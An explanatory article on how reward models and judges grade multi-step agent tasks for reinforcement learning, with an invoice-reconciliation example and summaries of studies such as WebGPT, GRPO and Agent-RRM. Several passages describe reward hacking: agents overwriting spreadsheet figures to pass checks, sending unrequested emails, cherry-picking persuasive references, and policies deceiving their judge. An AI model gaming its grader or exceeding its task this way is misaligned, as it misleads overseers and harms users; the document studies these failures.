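# Reward models for agent tasks that cannot be graded exactly, and why reinforcement learning seems to need them

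## What is an inexactly graded agent task, and what does a reward model do?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward behavior more likely. Developers apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, after those models have learned to write from very large collections of text. For some tasks, such as a sum with a known answer, a short program can compute the reward. For many others, nobody knows how to write such a program, so developers use a second model, called a reward model, that has learned from data how to grade the attempts.

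Reward models first became common in training chatbots to give single written answers. An agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, by calling tools and reading what they return. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) compare the two kinds of training in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than five hundred works. In chatbot training, the model receives a prompt, writes one response and gets one score. An agent takes many actions, some of which only produce text while others fetch information or change something outside the model, and it sees only part of its situation at any moment. The reward may come all at once at the end, or partly along the way for single steps (a process reward).

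### One round of training

Suppose a finance lead has a spreadsheet of supplier invoices and an inbox with the suppliers' emails. She asks an agent to reconcile the two and send her a memo on the discrepancies. The agent has tools to read and edit the spreadsheet, search the inbox, and open and send messages. The spreadsheet, inbox and tools make up the environment, and the developers train the agent in a copy that they can reset.

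A round of training begins with that copy in its starting state. The agent searches for an invoice number, opens a message, looks at a row of the spreadsheet, and continues until it sends a memo and stops. The full record of the attempt, including all actions, tool results and the final memo, is called a trajectory. The environment then resets and the agent tries again. The model being trained is a policy, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. Its actions are chosen partly by chance, so the attempts differ. For example, one attempt finds that a supplier billed twice, while another overlooks a credit note. After a handful of attempts, the grader scores each one, and the algorithm makes the actions in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable. Training repeats this over many tasks.

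The agent never sees an example memo written by an accountant. This kind of training gets all its information about quality from the scores, so it doesn't correct a fault that leaves the score unchanged.

### What a program can check, and what it cannot

A program can check some of what the finance lead wants. It can add up the rows and compare the result with the totals in the memo, and it can look for a sent message addressed to her. If the developers planted the discrepancies, it can also search the memo for each one's invoice number.

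The explanations are harder for a program to check. Suppose the spreadsheet lists an invoice at $4,200, the supplier's email lists it at $3,900, and the memo attributes the difference to an early-payment discount. That may be true, but the supplier may instead have corrected the invoice a week later, or a clerk may have mistyped the figure, and a search for the invoice number gives the same result in all three cases. The program also can't judge how useful the memo is. A memo that opens with the $300 difference helps the finance lead more than one that lists it after forty rounding differences, even though both contain the same facts.

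What the agent did along the way also matters. It might have written to the supplier to demand a refund that nobody asked for, or overwritten a figure in the spreadsheet so that the totals agree, which would help the attempt pass the check on totals. A developer who has thought of either act can write a program to catch it, but no one can list in advance every act that the finance lead did not request.

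This makes the invoice job an inexactly graded task, which is a task where no available exact check captures everything that makes an attempt good. An exact check is a program that decides success by a fixed rule, such as a test suite or a comparison with a known answer.

Whether a task can be graded exactly depends partly on how much effort goes into the checks. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weekly report that states a completion rate of 92% when the source rows give 78%. The report passes a check that the file exists, and it can pass a language model's overall judgment, but a program that recomputes the rate from the rows catches the error. Feng and colleagues therefore divide an office task's requirements into pass-or-fail tests and rubrics, which are quality criteria that allow partial marks. They used these to revise and select an agent's finished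 work. They suggest reinforcement learning as a possible extension but did not evaluate it.

### Degrees of exactness

Tasks with a known answer are at the exact end of the range. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for refining language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on such tasks. A verification function replaces the reward model and gives a fixed reward, 10 in that work, for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. The training set had roughly 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems with a known answer, and half were instructions with constraints that a function could test. Every prompt called for a single written answer, without tools.

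According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, a grading program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is hard to game when what it measures is the goal itself. That last condition is hard to meet, even in mathematics. In *Tulu 3*, when training moved a model further from its starting point, its average score across a range of evaluations typically fell, even though the checks were exact. The checks covered only the answers to the training problems, and the developers also wanted a model that was good at other things.

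Answer keys can also be wrong. A blog post, *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), describes a grader for a model that extracts facts from old military press releases from Afghanistan. The grader compares each field with the key and gives a reward equal to the fraction that match. But the key spells one province "paktya" instead of the usual "paktia" in 197 of its 4,822 records, so a correct answer loses marks unless the grader treats both spellings as the same. The post also discusses whether an invented value should be penalized more than a blank, which no answer key can settle.

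Tasks further along have tests that cover only part of the goal. A program may pass every test its developers wrote and still fail on an input they never tried. Computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software through its screens, have a similar problem. *UI-Mate* (2026) trains such agents with a separate checker program for each task, which inspects the state of the computer after the attempt. The checker must return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference state in which the task is complete. This requirement rules out some broken checkers, but not all. For the invoice job, a checker that looks only for a sent memo with correct totals would meet the requirement, but it would also return 1 for a memo with correct totals and false explanations. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a second stage to building the checkers, which examines whether each one captures the instruction or merely agrees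 with its own reference.

Reports and memos that could take many acceptable forms are at the far end of this scale. Developers often need graders for several points on the scale at once. The system in *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) uses exact matching when an answer is fixed and runs code against test cases. When a known answer can be worded in many ways, a trained model decides whether the response means the same as the reference. For search tasks, the system uses a model trained on comparisons between pairs of responses.

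A single reward can also combine exact and inexact parts. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a model to write small software tools. In one version of its system, the reward is the sum of three parts: up to 1 point for correct format, up to 1 for the share of test questions the new tool answers correctly, and half of a language model's score for code quality. That score ranges from −0.5 to 1, so the inexact part can contribute at most 0.5 of a possible 2.5 points.

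Tasks are hard to grade exactly for three different reasons, and all three apply to the invoice memo. First, its usefulness is hard to specify. The finance lead knows a good memo when she reads one, but she could not write down beforehand a rule that separates good from bad. Second, some checks take too much work to repeat at the scale of training. Whether the memo's explanations are true is usually a specific enough question, and an accountant with access to the files could answer it in an afternoon, but training needs a verdict on each of thousands of attempts. Third, people disagree about what the memo should contain. The finance lead wants a short memo and the auditor wants a complete one, so they disagree about whether to list the rounding differences, and neither closer examination nor a clearer rule would make them agree.

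A learned grader helps with some of these problems more than others. It can learn an unwritten standard from examples, and, provided it is accurate, it can replace a verdict that takes many resources to obtain with one that takes few. On a contested point, it can only reproduce the preference, or the average of preferences, that its makers put into it.

### Two senses of "reward model"

A reward model is a learned model whose output serves as the reward. The term covers two rather different kinds of model. The first is trained to grade. Developers collect scored attempts, or pairs of attempts labeled with the better one, and train the model to predict those judgments. The second is a general language model that a developer prompts to grade, without further training. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes the usual way to do this for open-ended written answers. The model receives the question, the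 answer and one criterion, and replies True or False. The answer earns the criterion's weight if the reply is True and nothing if it is False, and the result is used directly in reinforcement learning.

Papers differ in what they call a language model that grades attempts. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for graders of written answers, recommends "generative reward modeling" when the model's written judgements feed training, and "LLM-as-a-judge" for the technique in general. *RightDiff* (2026) uses "LLM-as-a-judge" for an off-the-shelf model without task-specific training, and "generative reward models" for those that write out a judgement before committing to a verdict, including models trained specially for the purpose. A prompted off-the-shelf model that supplies rewards is therefore an example of generative reward modeling in the first scheme and LLM-as-a-judge in the second. The word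 "judge" can cover any reward model that is a language model reading the attempt and giving a verdict in words or a score, whether it was specially trained to do so or only prompted.

People also use the term "reward model" when no training takes place. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) calls its grader a trajectory reward model. The grader is a general model that compares whole attempts by agents at coding, robotics and medical tasks, and the highest-scoring attempt is submitted. This is evidence only about choosing among agents' finished attempts. The policy doesn't change, so it can't drift towards whatever the grader overrates.

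A value function predicts, from a partial attempt, how much reward the attempt will go on to earn. It is easy to mistake for a reward model because both are learned models that output a number. When the agent is halfway through the inbox, with two discrepancies found and a dozen messages unread, the value function might predict 0.55. The reward model later scores the finished attempt at, say, 0.6. The value function is trained to predict the reward model's score, not the quality of the memo, so if the reward model scores long memos too highly, a perfect value function will predict those inflated scores.

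A value function can still start as a copy of a reward model. *Tulu 3* took all its rewards in this stage from exact checks, but got its best results on school mathematics when it initialized the value function from a general reward model.

### From rewards to an update

Training algorithms need to compare each reward with what the agent usually gets, and a value function can provide that baseline. A reward of 0.6 is high on a task where the agent usually gets 0.3 but low on one where it usually gets 0.9. The difference between the reward and the baseline is called the advantage, and it determines how strongly training reinforces an attempt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the dominant algorithm for language models, subtracts a value function's prediction from the reward. Zhang and colleagues note that this prediction typically requires a second network as large as the policy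 itself.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function and compares attempts at the same task with one another. The algorithm samples a group of attempts, collects their rewards, and computes for each one

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the attempt's own reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. The original experiments concerned written solutions to mathematics problems, 64 per question. The grader was a trained reward model even there, although its training labels came from a rule that judged whether the answer was correct.

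If four attempts at the invoice task receive rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6. The squared distances from the mean are 0.04, 0, 0 and 0.04, which average 0.02. The standard deviation is the square root of that average, about 0.141.

| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | +0.2 | +1.41 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
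| Fourth | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.41 |

This follows the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which averages the squares over the whole group. Dividing by one less than the group size, as statisticians often do with samples, would give ±1.22. According to *OR Else* (2026), that convention, the group size and the diversity of the rewards all affect how informative the estimate is.

When the reward comes only at the end, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. So the first attempt's pointless searches become more likely along with its good explanations. The two middling attempts, which scored 0.6, don't push the policy in either direction.

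The update uses only differences within the group. Adding 0.1 to all four rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, so a grader that is too generous to every attempt by the same amount does no harm. A grader doesn't even need to give absolute scores. The blog post on press releases describes graders that only rank the attempts in a group or pick the best. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale as well. Rewards of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 also produce advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a gap too small for the grader to judge reliably can affect the policy as much as a large one.

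If all four attempts had sent a memo with correct totals, an exact check on those two points would have given each of them 1. Every advantage would then be zero, and the agent would learn nothing from one memo explaining the $300 gap while another made up a discount. A reward model can score those memos differently, but it can also favour the wrong one. If it gave the 0.8 to the most confident memo and the 0.4 to the most accurate, the update would favour the confident memo with the same advantage of +1.41.

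## Why can't people or programs grade the agent's attempts?

A grader that may favor a confident memo over an accurate one is a strange thing to train against. Developers accept it because, for tasks like the invoice job, every other source of scores looks worse. Their argument runs like this:

1. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt.
2. For many tasks, no available program captures the goal.
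3. People can't score as many attempts as training uses.
4. Demonstrations, which are records of people doing the task, don't cover the situations an agent gets itself into.
5. So a model has to learn to stand in for the human grader.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues made most of this argument in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), before language-model agents existed. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the true score. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behavior and picked the better clip in each pair. A second network learned to predict those choices, and the agent trained on its predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. On eight robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward.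 With 5,500 comparisons on each of seven Atari games, the agent matched or beat ordinary training on some games but never got past the first level of Q*bert. These agents took many steps per attempt, but in small simulated worlds and without language.

### Does every attempt need a score?

The algorithm cannot learn from an attempt without a score, because it has nothing to compare. If developers graded only one attempt in a hundred, they would pay to run all hundred but the agent would learn from only one. Christiano and colleagues raised this problem with earlier systems, in which the agent learned only while a human trainer was giving feedback. An agent can need thousands of hours of play to learn an Atari game, which is longer than anyone would watch.

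The score can be as crude as a ranking, but someone or something still has to look at each attempt, so a cruder score doesn't reduce the grading work much.

### Goals that don't fit in a program

An Atari game keeps its own score, and a game of Go has a clear winner. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) contrasted these games with answering emails or running a business, where the objective exists only in the user's intentions. A developer can try to write a formula that approximates those intentions, but Christiano and colleagues warned that the agent will often maximize the formula without doing what the developer wanted.

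Their best example is a simulated one-legged robot learning to do a backflip. It isn't clear how to write a reward function for this, but people know a backflip when they see it. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright.

This premise is easy to overstate, because a developer who puts in the effort can check more of an office task than it first appears. A completion rate in a weekly report, for example, has an obvious formula, unlike a backflip. The premise applies only to what remains after the developer has written every check worth writing. For the invoice job a lot remains, including whether the explanations are true and whether the finance lead can use the memo.

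### The cost of human grading

Suppose a person needs 15 minutes to grade one attempt at the invoice job by reading the memo, opening the emails behind each explanation, and checking the spreadsheet for unwanted changes. Grading 100,000 attempts would take 25,000 hours. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so one training run would require 12.5 person-years of grading.

Real runs can be larger. NVIDIA's *Introducing Nemotron 3 Super*, the launch post for an open model designed for agents, reports more than 1.2 million rollouts, which are attempts in a training environment. Grading them by a person at 15 minutes each would take 300,000 hours, or 150 person-years. That is probably too high, because many of the attempts would have been quicker to grade than an invoice memo. NVIDIA scored them with verifiers, which need not be exact checks. Its guide for developers defines a verifier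 as code that scores attempts using tests or simulators, and also using reward models, language-model judges or human labels. So the 1.2 million figure is good evidence of how many scores a run can use, but not of how many of them exact checks could supply.

Human grading would also be slow. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training with a batch size of 8,192 and 16 attempts per sample. Even if the 8,192 counts attempts and not tasks, grading one batch at 15 minutes per attempt would take 2,048 hours. A hundred full-time graders would need about two and a half working days, and training would have to pause until they finished, because the next attempts should come from the updated policy. Two hundred updates would take about two years.

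Longer attempts make all of this worse. Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed a while to understand the situation in very short clips, but with longer clips the judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. The agent in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* could generate up to 48,000 tokens at first and later 64,000. At about three quarters of an English word per token, 64,000 tokens is around 48,000 words, or more than three hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Most attempts won't reach the limit. A grader could also skip to the final memo, but then she would miss an overwritten figure in the spreadsheet. She also has to search the inbox herself to find out whether the agent overlooked a credit note.

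In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, as an early browsing agent. It answered questions from a Reddit forum by issuing text commands to search the web, follow links and quote passages. Graders took about 10 minutes on average to compare two answers, even though the answers were only about a paragraph long and came with the passages they relied on. At that rate, the project's roughly 21,500 comparisons took about 3,600 hours, or nearly two person-years.

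Nakano and colleagues had already made grading easier by asking graders only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. Judging whether the claim was true would have required independent research. The easier task is faster and leaves less room for disagreement but, as the researchers acknowledged, it also gives the agent an incentive to cherry-pick references that graders will find convincing. Even with this easier task, two graders agreed only about 73% of the time, so a developer with an unlimited budget would still not get exact scores from one person per attempt.

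People could still grade the attempts in a small experiment. Three people could grade 2,000 invoice attempts in a month, but Nemotron 3 Super's training used about 600 times as many attempts.

### What demonstrations leave out

Developers could try to avoid scoring by training the agent to copy recordings of accountants at work, but the agent will sometimes do things the accountants didn't. For example, it might open an email from the wrong supplier and copy a figure into its notes. Few accountants made that mistake in the recordings, so few recordings show how to notice it and recover. The agent must then choose its next action in an unfamiliar situation, and a bad choice leads to an even less familiar one. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes such mistakes during training and gets lower scores when it fails to recover.

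I think this is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence on cost.

Leike and colleagues doubted that an imitator would perform as well in new situations, and suggested that a learned reward might carry over to them better than learned behavior. They also pointed out that demonstrations have to come from experts, whereas non-experts can often give feedback, and that recorded actions don't show the thinking behind them. Even a perfect imitator is only as good as the people it copies. Leike and colleagues ran no experiment to test these arguments.

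*WebGPT* provides some evidence on the last point. Graders preferred its best model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues took this as a sign that human feedback was essential, since imitation alone should not get past 50%, though they allowed that an imitator might win by being more consistent than the people it learned from. They also found that carefully tuning the imitation-only model closed much of its initial gap with reinforcement learning, so demonstrations can take an agent further than the argument suggests.

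Many of the demonstrations that models now learn to imitate come from other models, and these demonstrations have to be graded too. For one part of its training data, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes simulating 16 customer-service conversations for each scenario. A language-model judge assessed both the result and the steps, and the developers kept the successful conversations, 279,116 in total. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar filter for agents that analyze video. If an answer had a fixed structure, a program matched it with the reference. Otherwise, to pass the filter, a model had to judge the answer equivalent to the reference with a reported confidence of at least 0.90.

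### Letting a model stand in for the grader

If the first four premises are right, human judgment is too scarce to use on every attempt, but it doesn't follow that a model can replace it. Leike and colleagues said their approach depends on the assumptions that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, it's easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behavior.

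Leike and colleagues supported the second assumption with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. The invoice memo is only partly like this, because a grader can quickly see whether it opens with the largest discrepancy but may have to repeat most of the agent's search to check that nothing is missing. For tasks that are hard to evaluate, they proposed training other agents to help the evaluator. With a novel, for example, one assistant might summarize the plot and another check the grammar. They left open whether the assistants' errors would accumulate, and they didn't claim that the approach was guaranteed to work.

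Where the assumptions hold, the savings are large. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours of human work, worth around $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. But the reward model needed new human comparisons throughout training. When they collected comparisons only at the start, a Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

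### Training against the reward model or choosing with it

A reward model can be used with or without reinforcement learning. Nakano and colleagues trained one on about 16,000 comparisons and tried both. They trained the browsing agent against it by reinforcement learning. Separately, they had the imitation-only agent answer each question 64 times and used the reward model to pick the best answer, with no further training.

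Picking worked better than reinforcement learning. Graders preferred the picked answers to the imitation-only model's ordinary answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from the agent trained by reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods was little better than picking alone.

Nakano and colleagues offered several possible reasons for this result. Making sixty-four attempts uses more computation and lets the agent visit many more websites, and the reward model can score the attempts after seeing what they found. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning. Finally, the reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitation-only agents and answers picked from several attempts, so it may have been easier to exploit with reinforcement learning than by picking the best attempt. That last reason would make the comparison somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning. The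 result also comes from a single agent built on GPT-3, a model from 2020.

Still, the experiment shows that a useful reward model doesn't by itself justify reinforcement learning. The choice between reinforcement learning and picking among several attempts depends partly on how people will use the agent. Picking multiplies the computation needed for every question, while training happens only once, and Nakano and colleagues found some benefit from reinforcement learning when they had less computation available for each answer. Picking also requires attempts that can be repeated without harm, as web searches can. Sixty-four attempts in the finance lead's real inbox could send her sixty-four memos.

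### What developers do now

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes an agent that searches the web over many steps and writes reports. OpenAI trained it to do both through reinforcement learning on tasks that ranged from questions with known answers to open-ended requests with rubrics. A model graded the responses against the answers or rubrics, reasoning in writing before it gave a verdict. OpenAI used a model to grade even the questions with known answers, perhaps because a report can word the same answer in many ways.

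NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super Training Recipe* divides the work into stages: training with verifiable rewards in many environments, then software engineering, then alignment with human feedback. For the human-feedback stage, NVIDIA used a generative reward model, which it has released. Judging by its name, the reward model has 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), with 22 billion active at a time. Nemotron 3 Super itself has 120 billion, with 12 billion active. The grader was therefore about twice the size of the model it helped to train, and running a learned grader that large takes substantial compute.

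Training stages don't always separate exact from inexact grading. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* used a single stage of "verifiable" rewards for mathematics, code, office and productivity work, chat and safety. NVIDIA defines a verifier broadly, so the stage's name doesn't show that a fixed rule graded the office work.

NVIDIA's guide recommends algorithmic checks where a program can decide correctness, and reward models where rules can't capture nuanced human preferences. It also recommends running the reward function on 50 to 100 outputs before training and comparing the scores with the developers' own judgment. At 15 minutes per output, this takes 12.5 to 25 hours, which is feasible even for people who could never grade every attempt.

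### The "vibe check" objection

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the reward model used to train language models "just a vibe check" (excerpted in Willison, 2024). He argued that it gives high scores to the kinds of response that human raters tend to like, which is different from solving the problem. A model that trains against it for too long learns to game it. He added that nobody had convincingly demonstrated production-grade reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain, because real rewards are so hard to get there. He asked how anyone would objectively reward a joke, a summary of an article, or an answer to a slightly ambiguous question about installing software.

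Karpathy was talking mainly about chatbots that give single answers, but his point applies at least as strongly to agents, because their graders have more to read and can miss more. In *WebGPT*, for example, graders judged whether references supported an answer, and a reward model trained on their choices learned to predict what would persuade them.

One reply is that developers can also train reasoning models on problems without an answer key, by using learned rewards. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this with R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. In a later stage of R1's training, rules graded the mathematics, code and logic problems, while reward models trained on human preferences graded general requests. For helpfulness, the reward model scored only the final summary, not the reasoning.

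But R1 doesn't settle Karpathy's objection. He doubted that a learned reward would stay meaningful under heavy training, not that the algorithm could use one. A skeptic can accept that a little training against a reward model improves answers and still expect further training to produce answers that only look better.

Rubrics are a more direct response because they narrow the judge's question. A judge has less room to reward an impressive tone when deciding whether a memo identifies the invoice that a supplier billed twice than when deciding whether the memo is good. The judge can still be wrong, and the rubric can omit something important, so the reward remains a proxy. OpenAI's deep research agent shows that developers can use such proxies in training a commercial product, which weakens Karpathy's claim about production systems. It's weaker evidence of how well the rewards work, because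 OpenAI's account doesn't separate what the agent learned from rubrics from what it learned from questions with known answers.

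## How is a reward model for agents trained?

To train a grader for the invoice job, a developer needs graded examples of attempts at that job or a similar one. The examples might be pairs of attempts with the better one marked, single attempts marked as successes or failures, or attempts with written assessments. Their form largely determines what kind of grader she can train.

### Scores learned from pairs

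The traditional grader for chatbots is a scoring model trained on pairs of responses. Developers build it from an ordinary language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, r. For an agent, the model reads the task and the trajectory and returns r for the whole attempt.

The number has no unit, so training gives it a meaning by tying it to people's choices. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a rater picks attempt a over attempt b at

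P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The function σ turns any difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey, give the matching loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

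Suppose the model gives 1.2 to a memo that explains the $300 gap correctly and 0.4 to one that makes up a discount. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts a 69% chance that an accountant picks the correct memo. If she does, the loss is 0.37. If she picks the other one, the loss is 1.17. Training then raises the chosen memo's score and lowers the rejected one's. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability that the model gave to the choice she didn't make, which is 0.31 if she picked the correct memo and 0.69 if she didn't. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore hardly change it. This makes training efficient, but once the model is mostly right, a mislabeled pair changes it more than a correctly labeled one.

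The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. That suits GRPO, which also ignores a constant added to every reward in a group. But each pair normally contains two attempts at the same task, so training doesn't put scores for different tasks on a common scale. Scores of 1.2 for an invoice memo and 0.9 for a travel booking don't show which agent did better.

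### Success classifiers

A classifier learns from single attempts, each labeled 1 for success or 0 for failure. It outputs a probability of success, p, and its loss is −log p for a success and −log(1 − p) for a failure. When p is 0.7 for a memo, the loss is 0.36 if the memo was a success and 1.20 if it was a failure.

The developer doesn't need two attempts at the same task, so she can use any past log whose outcome she knows. The output also has a meaning by itself, so she could, for instance, discard every attempt that scores below 0.5, which would make no sense with Bradley–Terry scores.

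The drawback of binary labels is that somebody has to draw a line between success and failure. A memo that misses one credit note and a memo full of invented explanations both get a 0, so the labels don't show which is worse. The classifier may still rank the near miss higher because it looks more like a success, but the loss doesn't require this. If raters give marks out of ten instead, the model can learn to predict the mark, with squared error as its loss.

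Both the scoring model and the classifier return a number without writing out any reasoning. When an attempt is long, they may have to detect in a single reading that a figure in the memo contradicts an email the agent opened thirty steps earlier.

### Judges that learn to reason

A judge can write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, and reinforcement learning can train it to do this better. This works because verdicts can be graded exactly even when the work being judged cannot. If the developer already knows which of two answers is better, a one-line program can check the verdict.

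*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) applies this to pairs of single written answers. The judge reads the question and both answers, reasons at whatever length it needs, and names a winner, with no ties allowed. The reward depends only on this choice, +1 if it is right and −1 otherwise. GRPO samples several judgments of each pair and makes the reasoning that led to correct verdicts more likely. The judges' base models had already learned to reason by training on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1.

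The same work also trained judges on the same data and base models to answer immediately. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter judge got 98.3% with reasoning and 90.9% without. Over the whole benchmark the gap was less than one point, because the judge that answered immediately did better on difficult chat comparisons (85.1% against 81.1%). A scoring model called Skywork-Reward scored higher than both overall, at 94.3%. But when it had to pick the best of 32 answers to mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, its picks averaged 55.8% correct, against 77.4% for the reasoning judge. So reasoning helps most when the verdict depends on working something out. Much of the invoice grading is like that, since a judge has to compare the memo's figures with the emails.

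Judges can learn to give scores in a similar way. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, score written answers from 0 to 9, and treated its scores as correct. A smaller judge then earned

reward = 1 − (its score − correct score)² / 81

or −1 if it gave no valid score. When the correct score is 7, a judge earns 0.99 for a 6, 0.95 for a 5 and 0.40 for a 0.

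In this experiment, reinforcement learning taught the judges little about judging. They had already learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and scores, and reinforcement learning mainly reduced malformed output, from between 5% and 10% of cases to under 1%. Liu, Yu and colleagues also tried judges that skipped the imitation stage, and concluded that access to the stronger model's reasoning was essential. *Reward Reasoning Model* needed no such examples, but it mostly counted correct verdicts, while Liu, Yu and colleagues trained new policies against each judge and had gpt-oss-120b score the results. Some of those policies earned their high scores by deceiving gpt-oss-120b, so the finding is better evidence about how to reproduce a stronger model's verdicts than about how to get good answers.

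Reasoning judges also need a lot of compute. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train each policy and another 32 to run the judge.

### Agent-RRM, a judge for tool use

*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng et al., 2026) introduces Agent-RRM, a reasoning judge for multi-step agents. The judge reads a trajectory without seeing the correct answer. It then writes an analysis of the agent's reasoning and tool use, followed by a short critique that tells the agent its specific faults, and finally a score between 0 and 1.

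To make the training data, Fan and colleagues collected trajectories from a range of agents and had gpt-oss-120b write all three parts for each one. They instructed it to look for unnecessary or missing tool calls, unverified guesses and made-up tool results. They first trained Agent-RRM, which started as the general model Qwen3-8B, to imitate 28,000 of these assessments, then used reinforcement learning with GRPO on another 90,000. The paper doesn't specify the reward Agent-RRM received in this second stage, but it was most likely based on how close its score was to gpt-oss-120b's.

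The agent also started as Qwen3-8B. It had six tools, including web search, a browser and a Python interpreter, and it worked on questions with known answers. Fan and colleagues tried three ways of using the judge's output:

- Reagent-C uses only the critique and involves no training of the agent. The agent makes an attempt, reads the critique and tries again.
- Reagent-R uses only the score. The reward for each attempt is the result of an exact check on the answer plus 0.3 times the judge's score.
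- Reagent-U uses both. The agent makes an attempt, reads the critique and makes another. Training puts the first and second attempts into one group, gives each the same kind of reward as Reagent-R, and computes the advantages across the whole group. After training, the agent works without critiques.

The weight of 0.3 limits the judge's influence less than it seems to. If the exact check gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong attempt can earn at most 0.3, so it never outscores a correct one. But on a hard question, all the attempts may be wrong, and their rewards then differ only in the judge's scores. Because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards, multiplying those scores by 0.3 changes nothing, and the judge's scores alone determine what the agent learns from that group. A learned score can help most in such groups, but nothing there corrects the judge's mistakes.

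The results below are percentages of correct answers. GAIA, WebWalkerQA and xbench test search and tool use, Bamboogle questions require combining facts, and AIME24 is a mathematics competition.

| Agent | GAIA (text) | WebWalkerQA | xbench | Bamboogle | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 21.4 | 29.0 | 9.0 | 53.6 | 46.7 |
| Reagent-C (critique, no training) | 25.2 | 35.5 | 15.0 | 61.6 | 56.7 |
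| Trained on the exact check alone | 34.0 | 43.5 | 32.0 | 61.6 | 50.0 |
| Reagent-R (check and score) | 36.9 | 45.3 | 41.0 | 72.8 | 53.3 |
| Reagent-U (check, score and critique) | 43.7 | 46.2 | 43.0 | 76.8 | 60.0 |

Adding the score improved every result in the table, though some of the gains are small. Of the 103 tasks in the GAIA test, the agent trained on the exact check alone solved 35, Reagent-R solved 38, and Reagent-U solved 45. On school mathematics, which the table leaves out, Reagent-R did slightly worse than the agent trained without the judge (94.1% against 94.5%).

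Fan and colleagues also tested different weights for the judge on AIME24 and xbench. Performance rose as the weight increased from zero, stayed level between 0.2 and 0.4, and fell slightly at 0.5. They suggest that a larger weight puts too much emphasis on intermediate steps and too little on finishing the task.

It is harder to tell how much the critiques contribute, because Reagent-U also gets a second attempt at each question during training. The paper includes one example where the critique seems to have helped and one where it may not have. In the first, the agent had to find the force of an explosion according to *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and name the US nuclear test with the same yield. It guessed about 5 megatons and named the wrong test. According to the critique, it had never opened the Britannica page. On its second attempt the agent opened the page, found a figure of 15 megatons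 and answered correctly. In the second example, the agent had to work out how many hours each of four painters worked, and it wrongly divided the total by four. The only fault noted in the critique was a Python call that printed nothing. The second attempt was correct anyway, so a second try without any critique might have done as well.

These results all come from tasks with known answers, and the reward always included the exact check. They show that adding a judge to an exact check can help an agent of this size. Fan and colleagues believe that Agent-RRM would suit open-ended tasks because it doesn't need the correct answer, but they left that for future work.

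### Where the labels come from

Each of these graders learns to reproduce the verdicts it is trained on, including the mistakes. People are the most direct source of verdicts when the goal exists only in a user's head, but they reward what they can see. If an accountant compares two memos without opening the inbox, the model will learn what makes a memo look trustworthy, not whether it is accurate.

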